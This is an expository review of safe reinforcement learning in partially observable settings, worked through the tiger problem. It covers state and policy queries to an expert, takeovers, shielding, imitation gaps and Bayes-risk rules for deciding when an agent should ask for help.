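# Safe reinforcement learning that asks an expert when uncertain, under partial observability

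## Acting with a hidden state and unknown rules

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions by acting and receiving numerical rewards. The agent usually learns by trial and error, trying both good and bad actions and coming to prefer those that earn more reward. A bad action does little harm in a game or simulator but can do a great deal when it affects patients, vehicles or customers. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues, 2025) describes exploration in the real world as costly, slow and unsafe.

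Safe reinforcement learning studies how to limit that harm. One approach lets the agent consult an expert, either a person or another program, when it is too uncertain to decide alone. Each request, called a query, takes up some of the expert's limited time. The approach matters most when the agent cannot see its full situation. For example, a voice-operated assistant has to infer what its user wants from distorted audio, and a program that recommends treatments has to infer the illness from symptoms. Such an agent may also be wrong about how its world works, such as how often the speech recogniser makes errors.

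### States, policies and beliefs

The standard starting point is the Markov decision process, a model in which the agent sees everything. At each step the world is in a state s. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward R(s, a), and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′). Only the current state and action affect what comes next. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The return is the total reward from some point onward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

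return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁, … are the successive rewards, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value function V(s) gives the expected return for an agent that starts in state s and follows a given policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) gives the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy could simply pick the action with the highest one. The difference between two actions' Q-values in the same state is the expected return lost by choosing the worse action.

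In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot observe the state directly. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define a POMDP as a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O). The first four parts are the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of an ordinary Markov decision process. Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The agent needs memory because reacting to the latest observation alone works badly. For example, a robot in an office building would do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same.

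The belief b supplies it. This is the agent's probability distribution over the hidden states, given everything it has done and observed. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum carries the old belief forward through the possible transitions. The factor O then gives more weight to states that make the observation more likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. Once the agent has the correct belief, the rest of its history adds no information about the current state. A policy for a POMDP therefore maps beliefs to actions, and values and Q-values become V(b) and Q(b, a).

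Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, and one of their examples is asking for directions. A query to an expert can likewise be modeled as an action with a penalty and an informative reply.

### The tiger problem

The same paper contains a small example that researchers have used ever since. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the safe door gives a reward of +10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen. Listening gives a reward of −1, and the agent hears a growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

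Suppose the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left, listens, and hears a growl on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so only the observation changes the belief:

b(left) = (0.85 × 0.5) ÷ (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

If p is the belief that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door gives an average reward of 10p − 100(1 − p). This is −45 at a belief of 0.5 and −6.5 at 0.85, so after one growl on the left the agent still does better to listen again, despite the penalty for listening. A second growl on the left raises the belief to 0.97 and the average reward to +6.7, while a growl on the right returns the belief to 0.5.

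Under the best long-run policy that Kaelbling and colleagues computed, the agent listens until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other, then opens the opposite door. With a hearing accuracy of 0.65, it needs a lead of five growls. Researchers still use versions of the problem, and *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) includes two, with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7.

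### Three kinds of uncertainty

State uncertainty means not knowing which hidden state the world is in. In the tiger problem, the agent doesn't know which door hides the tiger. Listening reduces this uncertainty, but it returns in full each time the problem restarts.

Model uncertainty is uncertainty about the rules, meaning the transitions, observation probabilities or rewards. For example, an agent may assume that its hearing accuracy is 0.85 when it is actually 0.65. After two growls on the same side, it opens the other door, believing with probability 0.97 that the door is safe. The correct probability is 0.78, so the average payoff of opening is −14.7 instead of the +6.7 the agent expects. The agent can't detect this error from its belief about the tiger, because it computed that belief from the wrong rules. In *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments*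 (2012), the agent starts out unsure how the tiger chooses its door, how accurate its hearing is on each side, and how large the penalty is. More data can reduce model uncertainty, and the gain lasts as long as the rules stay fixed.

Outcome randomness is the spread in results that remains when the agent knows the rules exactly. Even the best policy for the standard tiger problem opens the tiger's door about 3 times in every 100 openings. Two episodes that begin with the same two growls can end with totals of +8 and −102. More play does not remove this spread, but an expert who could see behind the doors would.

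Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, use a pair of experiments to separate model uncertainty from outcome randomness. They describe the experiments for problems with a visible state, but the idea also applies to the tiger problem. The first experiment fixes the accuracy at 0.85 and runs the "lead of two" policy many times. Single episodes scatter widely around an undiscounted average of about +4, and that scatter is outcome randomness. The second experiment draws several accuracies that the agent considers possible and computes the average for each. The average is about +4 at 0.85 and about −18 at 0.65. The differences between these averages come from model uncertainty.

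### Unknown rules as extra hidden state

An agent can handle unknown rules in a POMDP by treating them as part of the hidden state. In the tiger problem, the hidden state then consists of the tiger's door and the hearing accuracy, which never changes. *Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes. Problem Sets and Internet Supplement* (2016) gives this construction for a single unknown parameter. Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy (2012), in *Reinforcement learning with limited reinforcement*, apply it to whole models, so the hidden state combines the state of the world with the complete set of rules. One application of Bayes' rule then updates the agent's belief about both. In principle, this also determines how much the agent should explore, because learning the rules becomes another way of gathering information about the hidden state.

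Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning*, developed a version based on counting, the Bayes-adaptive POMDP. Their tiger agent knows the rewards and transitions but not its hearing accuracy. It starts as if it had already heard eight growls for each position of the tiger, five of them from the correct side, which implies an accuracy of 62.5% when the truth is 85%. If it then hears a growl on the left, there are two possible cases. If the tiger is on the left, the growl was correct, and the count of correct growls for that side rises from five out of eight to six out of nine. If the tiger is on the right, the growl was false, and the count of false growls for that side rises from three out of eight to four out of nine. The agent does not know which case it is in, so it keeps track of both, with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375 respectively. Each case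 combines a state with a full set of counts, which Ross and colleagues call a hyperstate.

However, the number of hyperstates can grow quickly. Ross and colleagues proved that after t steps a belief can contain up to |S|^(t+1) hyperstates, where |S| is the number of ordinary states. For a problem with 36 states, the bound after ten steps is about 10¹⁷. Looking ahead also takes a lot of computation, because every action can lead to every observation. The tiger problem has three actions and two observations, so a search three steps deep has 6³ = 216 branches, and a search ten steps deep has about 60 million.

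POMDPs are hard to solve even without this enlargement. The exact algorithm of Kaelbling and colleagues became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. Finding an optimal policy over an unlimited horizon is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every POMDP. By 2012, approximate methods could plan with tens of thousands of states if the rules were known.

When the rules are unknown, only approximate solutions are practical. Ross and colleagues showed that the agent can stop counting at some limit and lose only a small, bounded amount of value, but the resulting finite problem is usually still too large to solve. Their working algorithm keeps a few hyperstates and searches a few steps ahead. On the tiger problem, it did well with only two hyperstates and a three-step search. *Monte Carlo Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) reports a similar result with a different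 approximation. Over 100 episodes, an agent that began with an expected error rate of 37.5% came close to the performance possible with the true rate of 15%. These results are encouraging, but the problem is very small, and the agents could open the tiger's door as often as they needed to learn.

### What "safe" can mean

Authors use the word in at least three senses, and the same behaviour can pass under one and fail under another.

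Sometimes "safe" means a small expected loss compared with the best available action. The average of that loss over all the models the agent considers possible is the Bayes risk, which is often used to decide when to ask. By this standard, opening a door at a belief of 0.97 is safe, because the average payoff is positive and higher than that of listening again.

Others define safety through constraints. The designer names events that should rarely or never happen, or gives them a separate penalty, and judges the agent by the number of violations. An agent following the best tiger policy commits about three violations per 100 openings, and whether that is acceptable depends on how many the designer allows.

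The strictest sense of "safe" concerns irreversible mistakes. If the tiger kills the player and each door carries a 3% risk, the player is more likely dead than alive after opening 23 doors. The expected-loss calculation leaves out this cumulative risk when the problem restarts after every opening.

Trial and error conflicts with all three. An agent can keep its expected loss small only if it already knows the rules fairly well, and it learns them by making errors. Ross and colleagues saw this in a second test, where a robot earned +10 for sampling a good rock and −10 for a bad one while learning how reliable its rock sensor was. When the robot started out overconfident, assuming one error in 17 readings, it made serious mistakes early on and took about 80 episodes to reach near-optimal returns. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that most reinforcement learning agents must receive a large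 penalty before they discover that an action leads to it.

An agent that learns constraints from experience finds out that an action is forbidden by taking it and violating a constraint. This problem is worse when the danger is rare. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes an environment in which one region offers a short route to reward but carries a small chance of disaster. An agent that doesn't encounter the disaster early will learn to favor the region and keep returning to it.

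An agent cannot learn to avoid an irreversible mistake by first making it. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) includes a tiger problem in which the player can die and the agent does not know how accurate its hearing is. The agent's regret, its total shortfall against the best policy, grew more and more slowly, which indicates that it was learning. But each death ended only one episode, and the player was alive again at the start of the next. Outside such experiments, the agent may enter what is often called a trap, a state from which no later action can recover, and this may end its learning permanently.

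### Shields and experts

An alternative to learning from mistakes is to use a shield, a filter that removes unsafe actions from the agent's choices. Carr and colleagues built shields for POMDPs. The designer lists the states to avoid and, if desired, states that the agent must eventually reach. The shield tracks the set of states the world could be in, ignoring how likely each one is. It permits an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, some policy can still avoid every bad state with certainty and reach the required ones with probability one.

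Shielding requires a partial model of the environment. The designer must know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities or the rewards. If the only requirement is to avoid bad states, the model may include transitions that never occur, as long as it includes all those that do. With less knowledge, a shield with the same hard guarantee is generally impossible. In the experiments, shielded agents stayed safe throughout training and often learned faster. Unshielded agents made unsafe choices even when they received the set of possible states as an extra input, and some still did so after training.

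A second limit is computation, since the number of sets to track grows exponentially with the number of states. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) reduce this computation by splitting the environment into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and computing a smaller shield for each. They report safe learning in environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier model-based methods could handle. The method still requires a list of possible transitions.

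In the tiger problem, a shield that must avoid the tiger with certainty would block both doors forever and permit only listening. The agent could hear a growl from the left wherever the tiger is, so no amount of listening can prove that either door is safe.

An expert can help in this position by naming the tiger's door or the right door to open. The agent needs no prior list of possible transitions because it can get the missing knowledge from the expert while acting. Doshi-Velez and colleagues use such advice to let an agent infer the consequences of a dangerous action without taking it. This approach gives weaker assurance than a shield, which checks every action against a model that the designer supplied in advance. An agent that relies on an expert has to recognise in time that it should ask, and the expert's answer has to be right.

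## What the agent can ask for: the state, the right action, or a takeover

An agent can ask an expert for three kinds of help. In a state query, it asks for the current hidden state or part of it. In the tiger problem, the answer might be "the tiger is on the left". In a policy query, it asks which action to take now, and the answer might be "listen" or "open the right-hand door". In a takeover, the expert chooses the actions for several steps, for example until a door is open. Researchers use the term "deferral" when the expert's choice replaces the agent's, whether for one step or several.

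If the expert tells the agent the state, the agent learns a fact about the world that it can use to work out its rules. If the expert gives the right action, the agent learns what to do for that one decision, but not why. If the expert takes over, the agent sees a whole sequence of competent actions, but only along the path the expert happens to take.

### State queries and MEDUSA

When an agent learns its rules by counting, a state query reveals whether each growl was correct or false, so the agent no longer has to track both cases.

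Jaulmes, Pineau and Precup, in *Active Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2005), based their MEDUSA algorithm on this idea. The agent knows the rewards and the possible states, actions and observations, but some or all of the transition and observation probabilities are unknown. It represents this uncertainty with Dirichlet distributions, which are probability distributions over sets of probabilities. Each has one count per outcome, and the estimated probability of an outcome is its count divided by the total. Counts of 500 correct and 300 false growls give the same estimate of hearing accuracy as counts of 5 and 3, but with much more confidence.

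The algorithm works as follows:

1. The designer sets the starting counts and fixes any probabilities that are already known. Several probabilities can share one set of counts, for example if a sensor is equally noisy everywhere.
2. The agent draws a number of complete models from the distributions, typically 20, and computes a near-optimal policy for each.
3. At each step, the agent picks one model at random, with likelier models having a higher chance, and takes the best action according to that model.
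4. After the next observation o, the agent decides whether to query. If it does, the expert reveals the state s before the action and the state s′ after it.
5. The agent adds a learning rate λ, between 0 and 1, to two counts: the count for moving from s to s′ under that action, and the count for observing o in s′.
6. The agent recalculates the weight of each model. At regular intervals it discards the least likely model, then draws and solves a new one.

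The agent uses the answers only to improve its models, because the expert is meant to be available only during learning. The answers can therefore arrive late, which suits a robot that acts faster than a person can reply. But a query doesn't protect the agent right away. Even if the expert has just told it that the tiger is on the left, the agent may still open the left-hand door if it has heard misleading growls.

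In the tiger problem, Jaulmes and colleagues compared several triggers, such as querying at every step or only when the sampled models disagreed about the best action. The choice made little difference. In *A formal framework for robot learning and control under model uncertainty*, the same authors used a stricter trigger for larger problems. The agent queries only if all three of these conditions hold:

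- it has lost track of the state since the last answer;
- the counts that the answer would update are still low;
- the sampled models predict clearly different returns, or the agent has made fewer than a set minimum of queries.

The minimum is there because all the models can be equally bad at the start, and their agreement then means little.

In the tiger problem, when all transition and observation probabilities were unknown, the agent needed 200 to 300 queries to estimate them accurately and about 2,000 to reach the optimal reward. The much larger robot experiment simulated a motorised wheelchair looking for a moving caregiver, in a model with 362 states, 24 observations and 5 actions. The agent had to learn 52 parameters describing the caregiver's movements and the robot's sensors, starting with no information about them. It converged after roughly 12,000 steps and 9,000 queries.

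A program that simulated the caregiver answered these queries. At ten seconds per answer, a person would have needed 25 hours. Jaulmes and colleagues suggest that the caregiver could carry a GPS device that answers automatically, and that better starting information would reduce the number of queries.

Jaulmes, Pineau and Precup (2007), in *Apprentissage actif dans les processus décisionnels de Markov partiellement observables*, proved that the estimates converge to the true values for every parameter that the agent can reach. The proof requires the agent to make a query at every step, always have a non-zero chance of taking every action, and restart endlessly. These conditions suit a simulator better than a dangerous environment, because the agent has to keep trying harmful actions and no mistake can be permanent.

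### Putting a price on the state

An agent can also use answers about the state to choose its next action. Jaulmes and colleagues tested this in 2005 on the tiger problem, with three possible values for the hearing accuracy, by adding a query that carried a fixed penalty. The agent kept using the query forever, instead of only while learning, when the penalty was small, and never used it when the penalty was large.

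The payoffs explain the first result. Querying and then opening the safe door earns 10 minus the query penalty. The "lead of two" policy earns an average of about 4 per opening, so querying every time does better at any penalty below about 6. A designer who wants the agent to become independent therefore can't rely on a low query penalty.

Armstrong-Crews and Veloso (2007), in *Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, studied the extreme case, in which the world produces no observations. At each step the agent either acts or takes a fixed penalty to learn the exact state from an "oracle", which may be a person or a very accurate sensor. Between queries, the agent's belief depends only on the last state it learned and the actions it has taken since. Planning is easier because gathering information and acting on the world are separate choices. Their algorithm solved a problem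 with hundreds of thousands of action-states and greatly outperformed an earlier approximate method.

*Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs* (Nam, Fleming and Brunskill, 2021) extends a similar model to settings where the rules are unknown. One example is an intensive-care doctor weighing the value of another blood test against its cost. The agent observes the state at every step for a fixed number of episodes, estimates the rules from what it saw, and then plans when further observations are worth their cost. With high probability, the number of episodes in which it does clearly worse than the best policy is at most polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps per episode. The guarantee does not limit the harm in any one of those episodes.

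### Asking for part of the state

Often no expert can see everything. A driver can check a few roads for congestion but not the whole network. In *Near-Optimal Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Partial Online State Information*, Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) model the state as a list of d components and let the agent query only some of them at each step. They prove that an agent can fail badly if it tries to piece together the full state by querying different components in turn.

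The proof uses an environment that works like a combination lock. Each episode has H steps, and at each step the agent chooses among A actions. One secret sequence of H − 1 actions keeps the world in a good mode, and any wrong action puts it in a bad mode for the rest of the episode. The final reward is either 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 is ½ + ε in the good mode and ½ in the bad mode. Before that reward, the answers to the agent's queries have the same probabilities in both modes.

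Answers of this kind are easy to construct. Suppose the state consists of two coins, tossed again at every step so that they match in the good mode and differ in the bad one. An agent that can look at only one coin per step sees heads half the time in either mode. It has to try whole action sequences and compare their final rewards, which takes on the order of A^(H−1)/ε² episodes for A actions and H steps. With 3 actions, 11 steps and ε = 0.1, that is about 6 million episodes, up to a constant factor. An agent that could see both coins would notice its first wrong action immediately.

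Shi and colleagues found two kinds of structure that make efficient learning possible again. In one, the agent also receives noisy information about the components it didn't query, and this information is good enough to distinguish their possible combinations statistically. Querying more components then helps a great deal. With ten yes-or-no components, querying three leaves 128 possible combinations of the rest, and querying seven leaves 8.

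The other structure needs no extra observations. The components change independently of one another, and the agent asks about the same group of at least two components throughout an episode. Without queries, learning can still take exponentially many episodes even if the components are independent.

In both cases, Shi and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so running four times as many episodes halves the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall per episode. An algorithm with low regret can still make serious mistakes early on.

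### Policy queries

A person may know what an agent should do without being able to describe the state in the agent's terms. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that methods for simplifying a POMDP often produce states that mean little to a user. In their example, a user can more easily answer a robot that asks whether it should go to the coffee machine than one that asks the user to enter their last statement exactly. People also tend to be inaccurate when they express preferences as numerical rewards.

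The agent can ask a yes-or-no question about one action, or list several actions with its confidence in each. Doshi-Velez and colleagues assume that the expert knows how the world works and has access to the agent's history of actions and observations. The expert can then recommend the best action given what the agent knows, which may be to gather more information.

The answer says little directly about the rules. Suppose the tiger agent has one step left and has heard one growl on the left. It does not know its hearing accuracy a or the size L of the penalty for meeting the tiger. Opening the right-hand door is worth 10a − L(1 − a) on average, and listening is worth −1. If the expert says "listen", the agent can conclude that

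L > (10a + 1) ÷ (1 − a)

The penalty must therefore be above about 27 if the accuracy is 0.7, and above about 63 if it is 0.85. Both numbers are still unknown, but the range of possible penalties now depends on the accuracy, so the agent can no longer estimate the two separately. With more steps left, the value of each action also depends on what could happen later, so the agent has to solve each candidate model to check whether its best action matches the expert's.

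The agent would have learned from a state query whether the growl was correct, which is direct evidence about a, but it would have learned nothing about L. MEDUSA avoids this problem by assuming that the agent already knows the rewards, whereas an agent that makes policy queries can learn about them without first meeting the tiger.

### Takeovers

After a policy query, the agent has to deal with whatever happens next, and it may need to ask again at once. During a takeover, the expert chooses the whole sequence of actions, which matters when one good action is useless or dangerous without the right follow-up, as when a car has begun to overtake. But the expert has to be able to operate the controls and stay attentive for longer.

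A takeover also gives the agent different data, because the expert's choices determine which situations arise. The agent therefore sees little of the situations that its own mistakes would create. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots with two methods that differ in this way. In behaviour cloning, the learner imitates recordings of the expert acting. In DAgger, the learner acts and the expert supplies the right action for the situations it reaches, which amounts to a long series of policy queries.

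Handing control back can be a problem too. The agent can keep updating its belief during the takeover, using the expert's actions and its own observations. But if the expert was relying on something the agent cannot see, the agent may get control back in a situation it does not understand.

### An expert who can see the tiger

Suppose the expert can see behind the doors. At the start of each round, the agent asks what to do and the expert names the safe door, so the agent always earns +10 minus the penalty for asking. But the expert never recommends listening. An agent that learns by copying the expert sees "left" in half the rounds and "right" in the other half, with nothing in its own observations to explain the difference, so once the expert leaves, the agent opens a door at random.

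*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) works through this case, assuming that listening always reveals the right door. The copying agent earns −45 on average. An agent that listens once and then opens the right door earns 9, ignoring discounting (10 for the door minus 1 for listening). More demonstrations don't help, because none of them includes listening.

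Copying can also fail when there is no information to gather. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) describes a version without the listening action. Choosing the correct door earns 2 if it is on the left and 1 if it is on the right, and a wrong choice earns nothing. The copying agent again picks at random, because it has learned how often the expert opens each door but not how much reward each success brings. It earns 0.75 on average, while always choosing the left door would earn 1.

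An agent that tries to infer the rules from the advice can make a more dangerous mistake. Suppose it has one step left, has heard nothing, and wrongly believes that the expert knows no more than it does. The expert says "open the right-hand door". At a belief of 0.5, that advice makes sense only if 5 − L/2 is at least −1, so the agent concludes that the penalty L is at most 12, when it is actually 100.

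An expert who has only the agent's history would say "listen" in the same position, and copying that answer would teach the agent what it needs to know. *IGDrivSim* (2024) tested a learner with a limited view in a maze. The learner never learned to explore as needed from an expert who saw everything, but it quickly learned the best policy from an expert with the same limited view. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), a learner that can see only a short distance has to find a goal at one end of a corridor. It did better with teachers whose range of vision was closer to its own.

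An expert who sees the full state can still be a good teacher if the agent's history nearly reveals that state. Song and colleagues measure the remaining doubt as one minus the probability of the most likely state, averaged over histories. Their agent draws a state from its belief and acts as the expert would in that state. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, this agent falls short of the expert by at most twice the sum of the doubt over all steps. In the tiger problem, the doubt is 0.5 at the first step alone, so the bound is already 1 and guarantees nothing. In simulated walking and running tasks, where camera images reveal most of the state, copying the expert became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning as motor noise increased.

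Researchers have tried to close the gap by changing either the agent or the expert. Vuorio and colleagues infer the rewards from the expert's behaviour, then let the agent plan for its own uncertainty. The designer has to supply an estimate of the penalty for exploring, because the expert never explores. Li and colleagues train the teacher together with the student and repeatedly adjust the teacher's policy towards what the student can imitate. This is possible when the teacher is a program, but if the expert is human, a designer could instead show them only the agent's observations.

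Limiting the expert to what the agent can observe makes the expert less safe. An expert who only hears the growls will open the tiger's door about 3 times in 100, just as the best agent does, while an expert who can see the tiger will never open it. Seeing the tiger is better for preventing harm now, but an expert who shares the agent's limited view is better at teaching by example. State queries partly avoid this conflict. An agent that learns the tiger's position after each growl can work out how accurate its hearing is, and will then choose to listen when it plans.

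## Bayes risk as the reason to ask

An agent that can ask for help needs a rule for when to ask. Asking at every step wastes the expert's time, but an agent that never asks has to learn from its own mistakes. In 2008, Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed a rule that compares these drawbacks in units of reward, and they published a fuller version in 2012. The agent estimates how much reward it would lose on average by acting alone, and makes a policy query when that loss exceeds the penalty for asking.

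### The expected loss from acting alone

The agent doesn't know the true model of its environment, so it uses a set of candidate models. Each model m specifies all the transition probabilities, observation probabilities and rewards, and its weight p(m) is the probability that m is the true model. The same history can support different conclusions about the hidden state under different models, so the agent keeps a separate belief bₘ about that state for each model.

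If model m is true, some action a*ₘ has the highest Q-value, and any other action a loses the difference between the two. The Bayes risk of a averages this difference over the models:

BR(a) = Σₘ p(m) × [Qₘ(bₘ, a) − Qₘ(bₘ, a*ₘ)]

The term in brackets is never positive, so a Bayes risk of −4 means an expected loss of 4. The agent finds the ordinary action whose Bayes risk is closest to zero. If that action's expected loss exceeds the query cost ξ, the agent asks the expert and takes the action the expert recommends.

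Only model uncertainty can trigger a query under this rule. An agent that is certain how its environment works has a single model, and the best action in that model has a Bayes risk of zero, even if the agent has no idea where the tiger is. An expert who has seen only what the agent has seen could add nothing in this case, but the agent would also never consult an expert who can see behind the doors and could help a great deal.

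### One decision left in the tiger problem

Suppose the tiger agent has one decision left. Its hearing accuracy a is either 0.85 or 0.60, which it initially considers equally likely. It then hears two growls from the left. It heard either both correctly or both incorrectly, so the probability of this observation is ½[a² + (1 − a)²]. This is 0.3725 for an accuracy of 0.85 and 0.26 for 0.60. Bayes' rule therefore raises the weight of the 0.85 model to 0.3725 ÷ (0.3725 + 0.26) = 0.589 and lowers the weight of the 0.60 model to 0.411.

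| | Accuracy 0.85 | Accuracy 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the model | 0.589 | 0.411 |
| Belief that the tiger is on the left | 0.970 | 0.692 |
| Average reward for opening the right-hand door | +6.7 | −23.8 |
| Reward for listening | −1 | −1 |
| Loss from opening the right-hand door | 0 | 22.8 |
| Loss from listening | 7.7 | 0 |

The expected loss is 0.589 × 7.7 ≈ 4.5 for listening, 0.411 × 22.8 ≈ 9.4 for opening the right-hand door, and about 88 for opening the left-hand door. Listening is the least risky action, so the agent asks the expert when the penalty for a query is less than 4.5.

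In this example, 4.5 is also the value of the advice. The expert knows the accuracy and has heard the same two growls, so they recommend opening the right-hand door if the accuracy is 0.85 and listening if it is 0.60. The agent then earns 0.589 × 6.7 − 0.411 × 1 ≈ 3.5 on average, before the query cost, instead of −1.

After a single growl, the agent would not ask, however small the penalty for asking. One growl is no evidence about accuracy, so both models still have a weight of 0.5. Listening is the best action in both, so its Bayes risk is zero. The agent asks only when its uncertainty about the rules affects which action is best.

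The 2008 rule assumes that the answer removes all the risk. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) derives a more general version, in which the agent compares its current Bayes risk with the Bayes risk it expects after the answer, and asks if the reduction is worth the query cost. If the tiger expert gives the wrong one of the two recommendations with probability e, an agent that follows the advice still has an expected loss of (4.5 + 9.4) × e, so the query is worth about 4.5 − 13.9e. That is 3.1 at an error rate of 10% and 0.35 at 30%. Above about 32%, the agent does better to ignore the expert and take the listen action. Under the 2008 rule, it would accept a query cost of up to 4.5 at any error rate.

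### Looking only one step ahead

The second Q-value in the formula does not depend on the agent's choice, so minimising the expected loss is equivalent to choosing the action with the highest average Q-value across the models. But each Q-value Qₘ assumes that the agent will act optimally for model m from the next step on, which it could do only if it had learned by then that m was true. In effect, the calculation assumes that model uncertainty disappears after one step.

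Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that their method resembles QMDP, an older approximate method for POMDPs with known rules. QMDP averages Q-values over the hidden states, which amounts to assuming that state uncertainty will end after one more step. Their agent plans for lasting state uncertainty, because each Qₘ comes from solving a POMDP.

The shortcut can miss losses from later decisions, as the tiger problem shows. Suppose the agent has heard the same two growls but has two decisions left, with no discounting. Listening is now the best next action in both models, so its Bayes risk is zero and the agent doesn't ask. But with probability 0.71 it will hear a third growl from the left and still be unsure how accurate listening is. Its least risky action will then be to open the right-hand door, with an expected loss of 4.4. Without an expert, the agent will therefore lose about 0.71 × 4.4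 ≈ 3.1 on average because it doesn't know the rules.

Waiting is still the right choice here if the expert will be available later. The expert would say "listen" whichever model is true, so the agent would learn nothing by asking now. The calculated zero is more misleading if the expert is about to leave.

Because of the same shortcut, the agent never takes an ordinary action to learn the rules. *Spoken Language Interaction with Model Uncertainty* (Doshi and Roy, 2008) describes how an agent that acts on its average estimates can get stuck. Its example is a dialogue system that can either ask an open question or check a specific guess. If the system underestimates the reward for open questions, it always checks a guess and never discovers its mistake. This can happen even if the designer has marked the estimate as very uncertain. Querying an expert gives the agent another way to learn.

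### Learning from the expert's answers

An agent can solve the full planning problem, with the unknown rules as part of the hidden state, only when there are very few candidate models. Doshi-Velez and colleagues tried this on a small dialogue task in which only the rewards were unknown. Standard planning methods worked with four candidate models but gave poor solutions with 48.

For larger problems, the agent draws a random sample of models (50 in the 2012 experiments) and solves each one approximately. It then changes only the models' weights until it draws a new sample, which it does after every 100 interactions, or sooner if all the weights have become very small.

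The new models have to fit both the history of actions and observations and the expert's answers. MEDUSA could simply count transitions and observations, because its expert revealed the states. Here the states stay hidden, so the agent fills them in by a method called forward-filtering backward-sampling:

1. The agent starts with a guess at the rules and works forward through the history, computing its belief about the state at each step.
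2. It draws a final state from the last belief. It then works backward, drawing each earlier state with a probability that depends on how well that state explains the one after it.
3. It treats the resulting sequence of states as if it were true, counts the transitions and observations in it, and adds them to the counts in its Dirichlet prior.
4. It draws new rules from the updated distribution and repeats the process.

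For example, suppose the agent heard two growls from the left and one from the right in one round. If its current guess at the accuracy is 0.85, it will place the tiger on the left in 85% of its draws and record two correct growls and one false one. In the other 15%, it will record one correct growl and two false ones. Over many repetitions, the sampled rules reflect both possibilities in proportion to their probabilities.

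The agent never observes rewards, so the history contains no information about them. The agent draws guesses from a list of possible reward values that the designer supplies. Some guesses start from the original prior, and others from the average of the previous models' rewards. The better the best previous model has matched the expert, the more often the agent starts from that average.

The expert's answers then determine the weights. The agent solves each new model, replays every history that led to a query, and checks whether the model's best action matches what the expert recommended. If a model disagrees with k out of n answers, its weight is proportional to

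eᵏ × (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e is the assumed rate of mismatches under the true model. Doshi-Velez and colleagues write this rate as pₑ and set it to 0.3 in their tests, although in part of their derivation the same symbol stands for the probability of a match.

When e is 0.3, each disagreement multiplies a model's weight by 3/7 relative to a model that agrees. Ten disagreements reduce it by a factor of almost 5,000, but never to zero. This allows for mistakes by the expert and errors in the approximate solutions. It also makes good models easier to find. In a tiger problem with unknown accuracy and penalty, the models that matched every answer often occupied only a small region after 25 interactions, so a small sample could easily contain none of them.

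A fixed error rate counts all mismatches equally, whether the model's choice was nearly as good as the expert's or disastrous. Doshi-Velez and colleagues considered scoring models by the size of the loss instead, but found the necessary Q-values too hard to compute except in tiny problems. Researchers can use such scores when the state is visible. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the expert is more likely to choose actions with higher Q-values, so minor mistakes are more common than serious ones.

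### How much reward the agent can lose

Doshi-Velez and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the agent's performance. Let δ be the probability that, at a given step, the agent takes an action that is more than ξ worse than the best one. If V* is the value of the best policy and Rmin the lowest possible reward, the agent's expected value V′ satisfies

V′ > η × (V* − ξ/(1 − γ)) + (1 − η) × Rmin/(1 − γ)

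η = (1 − δ)(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ(1 − δ))

The theorem statement describes δ as the probability of a good action, but the proof uses it as the probability of failure, and the formula is correct only with the proof's meaning.

The proof assumes that the agent is either operating normally or trapped. In normal operation, it earns the best possible reward minus ξ at each step. With probability δ per step, it falls into a trap, where it receives Rmin forever. The limit's weight on normal operation is η.

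Even if δ is zero, the agent may lose ξ at every step, which adds up to ξ/(1 − γ). An agent that asked a perfect expert at every step would lose exactly that amount in query penalties. The theorem therefore guarantees no better performance than constant supervision would, though the agent may do much better in practice.

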